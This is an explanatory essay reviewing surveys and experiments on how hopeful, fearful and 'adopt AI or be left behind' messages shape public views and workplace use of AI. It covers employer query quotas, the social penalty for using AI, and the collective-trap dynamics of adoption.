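Warnings and promises about AI often describe it as if it were a person. Critics worry that this exaggerates what AI can do and feeds fears about jobs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language changes opinions. The researchers gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles, either about chatbots and similar systems or about the software that recommends films and products. Half of the packets described AI in human terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

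The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues compared 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. When they combined the results for the two kinds of technology, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no meaningful effect, and the other was unclear. The experiment can't rule out a small effect that builds up over years of reading about machines that think.

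Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for this was overwhelming. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but that result is harder to trust because they answered different questions about testing before and after reading. It was unclear whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI, and their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed.

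Like the Harvard survey, this part of the study compared people's answers with their own earlier ones. But the four other groups also answered questions twice, so Hou and colleagues could have used them as a rough comparison.

### Do warnings about jobs change what people want done?

Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three experiments to test whether people who come to believe that machines will take their jobs want higher benefits or retraining. She found that making people more aware of automation "did not decrease opposition to globalization" or increase support for policies to prepare workers, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that people who opposed trade and immigration still opposed them after seeing evidence that automation was the bigger threat to jobs.

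Zhang and Anil Menon later ran a similar experiment about AI, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Three groups each read that AI might cause widespread job loss by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about technological unemployment but didn't change their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

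Only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about job loss by itself, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found it more believable than a forecast of imminent disruption. If so, Amodei's period of one to five years may have made his warning less persuasive to the public, even though it better reflected what he expected. But Americans have seen much more capable AI since March 2024, and might now find a short deadline easier to believe.

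Average support for a policy can also stay the same when a message makes half of its readers five points more supportive and the other half five points less. In the United States and Germany, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that scientific information about automation's likely effects on work made people less worried. But its effect on which policies they wanted depended on what they had already believed about the future of work, and some groups moved in opposite directions.

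Other studies suggest that worried people want to slow technological change more than they want compensation. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* found that people concerned about technology supported slower innovation, but found little evidence that they wanted more compensation for those who lose out. In a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, workers watched videos of AI doing the main task of their occupation, which changed their support for regulating AI and taxing automation but not for ordinary redistribution. Workers may well prefer keeping their jobs to being compensated for losing them.

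At least one experiment had a different result. Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a reprint of the researchers' column, reports that fear of automation led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. People who tell workers to adopt AI would like roughly the opposite response.

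*What is Work For?* (2026) found a similar link in a survey of Denmark, India, Britain and the United States. Among workers who care most about status or community, those who thought AI would replace their job were more likely to favour redistribution. The link was weak and may not be causal, since workers who already distrust employers may both expect to be replaced and want employers taxed.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for the public to engage more with AI, argue that talk of extinction hasn't produced lasting activism. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. People do seem to worry more about these nearer dangers, but worry doesn't necessarily lead to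 action.

### What happens when people hear hope and fear together?

Most people hear both promises and warnings about AI, so experiments that use only one kind of message don't test how people usually encounter them. At least two experiments have used both.

In the earlier study, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, divided at random into four groups. One group read that some people say AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that some say it will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences in random order, and the last read neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

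| What people read | Average support for AI (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Hope | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Fear | 2.41 |

Only the difference between the group that read the hopeful sentence and the group that read the frightening one was statistically significant. The group that read both didn't differ significantly from any other. Pictures made a slightly bigger difference when they matched the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read the frightening sentence next to images of killer robots from films, and highest (2.70) among those who read the hopeful one next to images of Siri and Alexa.

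That experiment used a single sentence, which is a weak message, and took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested longer messages on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Three groups each read a different short speech by an imaginary politician, and a control group read none. The hopeful speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The fearful one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and profits for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain, gave both sets of predictions, and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers.

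The table gives the change in percentage points compared with the control group.

| | Hopeful speech | Fearful speech | Balanced speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +6.7 | +4.0 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +12.1 | +5.5 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | +0.8 (could be chance) | −3.5 |

On the first two measures, the balanced speech had an effect between those of the other two, though closer to that of the fearful speech on the demand for intervention. Fear may have been more persuasive, or people may have had more room to move in that direction. In the control group, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene. The fearful speech raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic about AI, presumably because pessimists had already considered job losses.

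Battiston and colleagues let people choose to sign a hopeful, a fearful or a balanced petition on Change.org, or to sign none. The balanced speech made people less willing to sign any petition, and nearly all of the drop was in willingness to sign the hopeful one. The fearful speech made people keener on government action but not noticeably more willing to sign. More than 40% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website.

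Among people who passed an attention check, all three speeches raised support for redistribution by just under three points. Since one speech praised AI and another attacked it, the effect probably came from thinking about the subject at all. Some of it could also come from who stayed in the study. Only people who read a speech had to answer questions about it before continuing, and poorer and less educated participants were more likely to quit at that point. Battiston and colleagues adjusted for this and got much the same results.

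About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference between the groups. That is some evidence that the effects faded, but with about 750 people in each group, the follow-up could easily have missed a difference of three or four points. The American election and the collapse of the German government in the meantime may also have affected the answers. Exposure to one speech is also a poor test of the effect of years of headlines.

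### What two-sided messages would predict

Psychologists call a message *two-sided* if it includes arguments against its own conclusion. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) notes that people generally trust such messages more than one-sided ones. But in a 1999 review of earlier experiments, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that two-sided messages tend to be more persuasive than one-sided ones if they answer the opposing argument, and slightly less persuasive if they only mention it.

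This research suggests that an executive who promises cures and admits dangers should seem more honest than one who only promises cures. He should also persuade more people to support AI if he answers the dangers convincingly. Evan Hubinger's statement that his company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence was honest, but it didn't answer the objection.

The prediction may not hold for extinction, because the problems mentioned in most two-sided messages are much smaller. A car dealer may gain a customer's trust by mentioning that a car is a bit noisy, but the salesman in Noah Smith's comparison probably wouldn't gain it by saying that his microwave might destroy humanity. A simpler prediction, based on research on competing messages, is that hope and fear roughly cancel out and leave people near the middle. The results from Bingaman and Battiston mostly fit this simpler prediction,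 except for those on petitions.

Neither experiment shows how mixed messages affect trust in people like Altman and Amodei. Bingaman's messages came from unnamed people ("some say"), and Battiston's came from an imaginary politician who wasn't building AI and didn't mention extinction.

### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would also use four groups, but all the messages would come from the same real AI executive. One group would read his promises, another his warnings and a third both, in random order. The fourth would read an equally long text by him on an unrelated subject, so that any differences between the groups couldn't come merely from reading a text and answering questions about it.

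Researchers would then measure three things:

- **Belief:** how likely people think mass unemployment, widely shared plenty and extinction are, with a separate question for each.
- **Trust:** whether they think the executive is honest and knows what he is talking about.
- **Behaviour:** whether they follow a link to a petition or sign up for a free AI course, since many people who say they will sign something never do.

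Researchers would ask again several weeks later. The most useful comparison would be between people who read both messages and people who read only one. If those who read both trusted the executive less than either single-message group did, combining the messages would be what lowered trust, as the Irish Times columnist suspected. If they trusted him more but still didn't sign up for anything, candour would have helped his reputation without changing what people do.

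The experiment would have to be large. In Bingaman's study, hope and fear each moved the average score 0.09 points from the control group's, while individual scores typically differed from the average by about 0.9 points. Researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and Bingaman's groups each had fewer than 510. If only a quarter of participants came back for the second survey, as in Battiston's study, researchers would have to recruit about 25,000 people. Longer and more vivid messages would probably have larger effects and need fewer people.

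## How does the message "adopt AI or be left behind" work on people?

Americans use AI much more than they did two years ago, but they don't like it any better. In Pew's surveys, the share of US adults who use chatbots such as ChatGPT rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). Pew reworded its question, but that probably doesn't explain the rise, because in 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, so anyone who had tried one once could say yes, while in 2026 it asked whether they ever use one. Over roughly the same period, Americans grew more pessimistic about what AI will do to jobs.

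Many people who use AI also worry about it. In February, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that at least 61% of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. At least 27% of adults under 30 must therefore both use chatbots and think AI is advancing too quickly.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Among daily AI users, 48% said they were worried about AI, almost the same as among all adults (50%). The share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72%, while the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. The sample wasn't random, so Pew's 49% is probably a better guide to how many Americans use AI regularly.

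Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, said that people adopt AI "because it is useful, convenient or expected of us". *Adoption pressure* refers to the last of these reasons. It comes from employers, peers or fear of falling behind, and people can feel it whether or not they find AI useful.

### Huang's warning and the "permanent underclass"

At a conference in May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told his audience that AI wouldn't take their jobs, but that "you're going to lose your job to somebody who uses AI". He recommended that everyone take advantage of the technology, according to a transcript, Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy* (2025). He also gave a hopeful reason, saying that only about 30 million people can program a computer but anyone can tell an AI what to do in ordinary words. In another interview, he called the warning about jobs the one thing "we know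 for certain", according to PC Gamer's *You can't raw dog it, says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Huang sells the chips that most AI companies rely on, so he benefits when people take this advice.

Huang's sentence makes the danger sound avoidable, because a worker can try to keep up with a colleague but can't do much about a machine that is better than she is. It also makes her responsible for avoiding the danger, although much of it is outside her control. If AI lets five bookkeepers do the work of ten and their firm has no extra work, five of them will lose their jobs even if all ten use AI.

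In Silicon Valley the same fear has a stronger form, the idea of a "permanent underclass". The journalist Jasmine Sun, who wrote a widely read New York Times essay about the idea, explained it to Truex in the interview *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* In this scenario, once AI can do everything a person can, rich people will rent machines instead of hiring workers. People who already own a lot will keep getting richer, and everyone else will live on welfare or do menial physical work, with no way to move up.

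Sun said the phrase is partly a joke and that most people in Silicon Valley don't sincerely believe it. But she often heard people in their twenties say they had to take a particular job to escape the underclass. *The Permanent Grind Class*, a first-hand account of the same circles, describes people who joke about the idea but are working harder than they ever have. When the writer asked how much money it takes to escape, the answers usually started at about $10 million.

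The advice has changed. Huang tells people to learn a tool, but someone who believes in the permanent underclass thinks she has to get rich before time runs out. If machines can do all the work, someone who is good at using AI is as easy to replace as anyone else, and only wealth protects her. The investor Marc Andreessen called the idea of a permanent underclass crazy. Even Sun thinks people in the industry overestimate how easily AI will take over other jobs, because they judge by programming, where a computer can quickly check whether the work is right, as it can't in most jobs.

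### Fear and the ability to act

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model of when such messages work. The listener first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems minor, she ignores it. If it seems serious, she considers whether anything would help and whether she could do it. If she thinks both are true, she acts to reduce the danger. If she feels helpless, she tries to reduce her fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is a fraud.

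The advice to adopt AI fits the first of these outcomes well because it gives people something to do. In his essay, for example, Matt Shumer told readers to spend $20 a month and an hour a day on AI. Warnings of extinction give most people nothing comparable to do.

The same message can also affect two workers differently. A 28-year-old paralegal whose firm pays for AI and offers training may sign up for a course, while a 60-year-old clerk who has never used a chatbot and has no one to ask may decide that AI is all hype.

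Research on other subjects supports the first half of Witte's model better than the second. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined the results of 127 papers, many of them about health. Fear appeals had a moderate effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and a larger one when the message told people what they could do. But messages without such advice didn't generally backfire.

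The evidence about AI is less direct. In *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked the 51% of Americans who never use chatbots why they don't.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Worried about personal information | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust the answers | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
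| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

Sixty-seven percent said they were unlikely to start within a year. Some of those who say they aren't interested may be in denial, as Witte's model predicts, but others, such as a retired gardener, may have no use for a chatbot. Either way, the message that everyone must adopt AI now hasn't persuaded them.

### Loss aversion

People tend to dislike losing something more than they like gaining the same thing. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this *loss aversion*, and estimated that losses count for roughly twice as much as gains. Suppose one speaker tells a designer that learning AI will raise her pay by $3,000, and another tells her that her pay will fall by $3,000 unless she learns it. Learning AI is worth $3,000 to her in both cases, but if losses count double, the second speaker has given her about twice as strong a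 reason to do it.

The phrase "left behind" appeals to loss aversion by presenting not adopting AI as a loss. Without the phrase, loss aversion might discourage someone from adopting AI, because they would certainly lose some evenings to learning it, and perhaps some pride in doing the work by hand, for a gain that might never come.

Kahneman and Tversky also found that people give small probabilities more weight than they deserve. That may help explain why the people in *The Permanent Grind Class* think they must hurry "even if there's only a small chance it's true". But someone who calmly weighed a small chance of lifelong poverty might work harder too, so working harder doesn't prove that loss aversion is the cause. Researchers have also disputed how general loss aversion is, especially when the stakes are small. A person's job is a large stake, but there is little direct evidence of how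 much loss aversion affects the decision to use AI.

### Copying colleagues

People copy their peers partly to learn from them and partly to avoid falling behind. If three accountants in an office start using AI and finish their monthly reports on Wednesday instead of Friday, a fourth learns that AI saves time. Their manager may also start to expect every report on Wednesday, and then the fourth accountant has to use AI even if she dislikes it.

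According to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*, a 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina told interviewers that she had to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even if it conflicted with her ethics.

Using AI can help or hurt a job candidate, depending on who is hiring. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll ran four experiments with 4,439 people. In one, 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well the chosen candidate had done a task. Dolan (2025) explained in *People who use AI may pay a social price* that managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose daily users.

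These preferences could widen the differences in AI use between offices. In an office where most managers use AI, an employee who avoids it may miss a promotion, so more people start using it. Employees have a reason to avoid AI, or hide that they use it, if few of their managers use it. The student in North Carolina has to guess which kind of manager will read her application.

### Employer mandates

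Some employers leave workers little choice about using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work, and 31% said their job required it. If everyone required to use AI does so, about seven in ten workers who use it are required to, though many of them may have started before their employer asked.

A mandate can make sense even if employees would benefit from using AI, because learning a new tool takes time and busy people tend to stick with what they know. Requiring everyone to try it may help them find a use for it. But employers can count how often people use AI much more easily than they can measure whether it helped.

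In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company that told roughly 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. Many employees tried the assistant for the first time, but a suspicious number stopped at almost exactly 200 queries, and 31% of all queries were repeated or unrelated to work. People in the technology industry call this padding *tokenmaxxing*, after the tokens that AI models process.

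The company later changed its incentives and lowered the target to 100. It did this at different times in different branches, which let the economists compare branches that had changed with branches that hadn't. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. The fall in useful queries was too small to distinguish from zero. Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%, perhaps because the staff had more time for customers.

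This is good evidence that the higher target wasted time at that company. Every branch kept a target, though, so it doesn't show that the company should have had none, and the original mandate did get people to try the assistant. The padding may also have done more harm among sales staff than among other employees, since their time with customers is worth a lot to the company.

Mandates can also make people resent AI. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some employers require staff to use a certain number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Arvind Karunakaran, a Stanford researcher, told the newspaper that mandates may raise productivity in the short run, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to meet the requirement without thinking. He found that people were much more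 likely to use AI when employers presented it as a way to develop their skills and careers.

The threat of layoffs makes that harder. In a survey cited in the same report, one-third of organisations expected AI to reduce their staff in the coming year. An employee who hears this and is told to teach her colleagues her best prompts may wonder whether she is helping to eliminate her own job.

### Accepting what seems inevitable

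People sometimes come to like what they can't avoid. The psychologist Kristin Laurin found in 2018 that people in San Francisco viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably just after it took effect than just before, although they'd had little time to see its results. If people respond to AI the same way, company heads who call its progress inevitable could lead them to approve of it as well as use it.

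In polls so far, American opinion of AI has stayed the same or worsened as its use has spread, so many people seem to be going along with AI without approving of it. One reason may be that people tend to justify a restriction to themselves when it is certain but resist it when it might not happen, as Laurin and her colleagues found in earlier research.

Many Americans evidently don't think the spread of AI is inevitable. Half of adults don't use chatbots, and Axios reported that opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed 48 data-centre projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025. Someone may believe that she can't avoid AI at work but that her town can refuse a data centre.

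### Two translators

An example shows why people might all adopt something that leaves them worse off. Suppose Ana and Ben are freelance translators who compete for the same clients, and each decides whether to use AI. The numbers in the table represent how well off each ends up, counting pay and effort.

| | Clients want no more translations than before | Lower prices bring in many new clients |
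|---|---|---|
| Neither uses AI | 10 each | 10 each |
| Only one uses AI | 12 for the one who does, 6 for the other | 14 for the one who does, 8 for the other |
| Both use AI | 8 each | 13 each |

In the column where clients want no more translations than before, if Ben doesn't use AI, Ana gets 12 by using it and 10 by not using it. If Ben does use it, she gets 8 by using it and 6 by not using it. She is better off using AI whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So they both use it and get 8 each, although they would have got 10 each if neither had used it. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. It could happen because AI makes both translators faster and they then undercut each other's prices until their clients get most of the benefit.

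Now suppose that lower prices bring in many new clients. Ana still does better with AI, whether Ben uses it (13 instead of 8) or not (14 instead of 10). The same is true for Ben, so they both use it again. This time they are glad that AI exists, because they get 13 each instead of the 10 they would get without it.

Ana and Ben behave the same way in both cases, so a high rate of use doesn't prove that people approve of AI or that they feel trapped. Huang's warning is also true in both cases, because a translator who refuses to use AI falls to 6 or 8 while the other gets ahead. Ana can tell from the warning that she should use AI, but not whether she and Ben will be better off once they both do.

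A pollster could tell the two cases apart by asking Ana, "Would you prefer that neither you nor Ben had AI?" She would say yes if demand is fixed and no if it grows. Asking whether she would give up AI if Ben kept it wouldn't separate the cases, because she would say no in both.

The example leaves out the clients, who get cheaper translations in both cases. A situation that traps two translators may still be good for everyone who needs a contract or a medical leaflet translated. The example also leaves out agreements. Ana and Ben could promise each other not to use AI, but each would be tempted to break the promise, and a third translator could ignore it. Workers who bargain together have more power. In 2023 American screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI, although a writer may still feel that she has to use it to keep up with other writers.

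### Social media as a collective trap

Economists have found what looks like a real case of the trap in social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) and explained the results for a general audience in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They define a product market trap as a product that people feel pressure to use because others use it, even though they would prefer it didn't exist.

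The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later pick an amount at random and make real offers to some of them based on their answers. The researchers then asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, if everyone taking part at their university deactivated at the same time.

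| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to deactivate alone | $55 | $47 |
| What they would pay for everyone to deactivate | $24 | $6 |

Users wanted $55 to leave TikTok by themselves, but on average they would have *paid* $24 for everyone to leave it together. Ana is in the same position when demand is fixed. She would lose 2 by giving up AI alone, falling from 8 to 6, but would gain 2 if Ben gave it up too.

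The researchers asked students who wished a platform didn't exist why they still used it. The most common answer was fear of missing out, which was the main reason for 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok. Only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without their maps app, so the students weren't just complaining about technology in general.

The results for TikTok don't fully agree. The measure based on money implied that 60% of its users would have been better off if everyone had left it, but when the researchers asked directly, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. This may be because some users would like a four-week break from TikTok but wouldn't want to lose it for good. Bursztyn and colleagues also acknowledge that the students aren't typical of all users.

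Much of what people get from social media such as Instagram depends on their friends being there, whereas a chatbot can explain a tax form to someone even if none of their friends use it. AI is therefore less likely to be a trap when people use it alone and for themselves, and more likely to be one when they compete for something limited, such as a promotion, a university place or a recruiter's attention. An applicant who uses AI to write 200 job applications may get more interviews, but if every applicant does it, recruiters receive far more applications and have no more jobs to offer.

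An experiment like the one on social media could test this. Researchers would offer workers money to give up AI for a month while others kept using it, then ask how much they would accept or pay for all their colleagues and competitors to give it up too. AI would be a trap for workers who wanted $300 to stop alone but would pay $50 for everyone to stop, and not for those who wanted $300 in both cases.

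### The penalty for using AI openly

Others may think less of employees who do as Huang suggests. In one of the experiments by Reif and colleagues, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees who had help from AI, from a colleague or from no one. They rated the employees who used AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others, whatever the employee's age, sex or occupation.

Other researchers have found similar penalties, though of very different sizes.

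- **Programming.** Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work*, asked 1,026 engineers to review identical code. Engineers who believed that the programmer had used AI rated the programmer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.
- **Reports.** Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted 68% of employees who hadn't used AI and 24% of those who had.
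- **Help from colleagues.** *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* found that people were less willing to help a colleague who worked with AI, partly because they saw the colleague as dependent on it.
- **Personal messages.** People criticise the use of AI much more for social tasks than for practical ones such as writing code or organising a schedule, according to University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. They think it shows that the person doesn't care.

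The penalty disappeared when Reif and colleagues described a digital task that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. People then rated AI users as slightly better suited to the work. Most of these experiments asked people to judge strangers, and Reif pointed out that a manager who has known an employee for ten years may not care how the employee wrote a report.

A study of real work adds evidence for the penalty. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers to sort images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist would later choose 30% of them for a second job at double the pay. Almog told some freelancers that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and told others that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

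Freelancers who knew that the specialist could see their use of AI switched less often, in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, or about 27 more mistakes per 1,000 images. Almog had told everyone that the specialist would choose people by their expected accuracy at the same task with the same AI, but these freelancers still seemed to fear looking unsure of their own judgment. Assuring them that the specialist knew about their good record didn't help.

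Their fear was reasonable, because when Almog later asked some of the freelancers to rate one another, they marked people down for following the AI. Accepting three more of its recommendations lowered a person's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer did, even though the raters' own pay depended on choosing an accurate partner.

Such penalties give people a reason to hide their AI use. In another experiment by Reif and colleagues, people who imagined using AI for a task said they would be less likely to tell their manager and colleagues than people who imagined using an ordinary software tool. Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* notes that the stigma can lead employees to hide their use of AI. Surveys may therefore undercount it. Hidden use also keeps colleagues from learning from one another and managers from checking work that may need review.

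The same office can both require AI use and penalize it. An employee with a quota of 200 queries and a manager who distrusts AI can meet the quota with trivial questions and not mention that the assistant also wrote her report. The company's figures would then include the trivial queries but leave out the useful work AI did. However, only 3% of non-users in Pew's survey called stigma a major reason for not using AI, which suggests that it doesn't keep most of them away. It probably affects how openly people use AI at work more than whether they try it.

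### Poor work and anxiety

Pressure to use AI can also produce what people call *workslop*, text that looks finished but leaves the reader to work out what it means or whether it is right. Tangermann reports that the head of a recruiting company received so many messages written by AI that she banned AI from internal communication. Another company head threatened to fire the next person who sent unedited text from ChatGPT. These anecdotes don't support Tangermann's suggestion that bosses in general now regret promoting AI, but they show how AI can shift work from the writer to the reader. If an employee saves ten minutes by having AI write a long memo and six colleagues each spend five extra minutes reading it, the company loses 20 minutes.

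It is harder to tell how much anxiety the message causes. More Americans fear for their own jobs than a year ago, and Sun describes young technology workers who think they have only a short time to find a good job and build wealth. Layoffs, high rents and news about AI could all contribute to these fears. Paul Argenti, an expert on corporate reputation quoted by Axios, thinks the first AI company to communicate well will win. Axios warned that companies shouldn't want customers who use a product only because they fear economic ruin.

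### People also use AI because it helps

The simplest explanation for the rise in use is that many people find AI useful. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 30% of US adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only 49% use chatbots, so about six in ten users think chatbots make them more productive, and about one in ten think chatbots make them less productive.

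The Rutgers figures also suggest that employers aren't the main cause of the rise in AI use. The share of employed adults who use AI for work rose by 12 percentage points between late 2024 and mid-2026, from 32% to 44%. The share of all adults who use it for personal purposes, which employers don't require, rose by 23 points, from 45% to 68%. In Pew's survey, the most common use was searching for information, which about four in ten adults did.

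Experiments confirm that some of the gains are real. In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that professionals finished short writing tasks about 40% faster with ChatGPT and did better work. The least experienced workers gained the most in the study of customer support, where workers resolved 15% more issues an hour with an AI assistant. They also did better during outages than they had before getting the assistant, so they had apparently learned something from it.

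People sometimes misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 the research organisation METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet thought it had made them about 20% faster. AI programming tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, but people may still misjudge the benefit. Users can also overestimate what they have learned. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average they correctly judged 49% of 12 statements about it, compared with 48% for all adults.

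Usefulness and pressure can also both explain why people adopt AI, because the pressure usually comes from the usefulness. Ana falls behind only because AI makes Ben faster. The exceptions are cases where someone merely believes that AI is useful, as when an employer sets a quota and gets thousands of pointless queries. Otherwise, the better AI becomes at a job, the more a worker loses by refusing it, whether or not she likes what it is doing to her profession.

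The same person may use AI willingly for one purpose and reluctantly for another. A student who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday would probably keep using it even if everyone else stopped. If she also uses it to polish her job applications, she might be relieved if all the other applicants agreed to stop.
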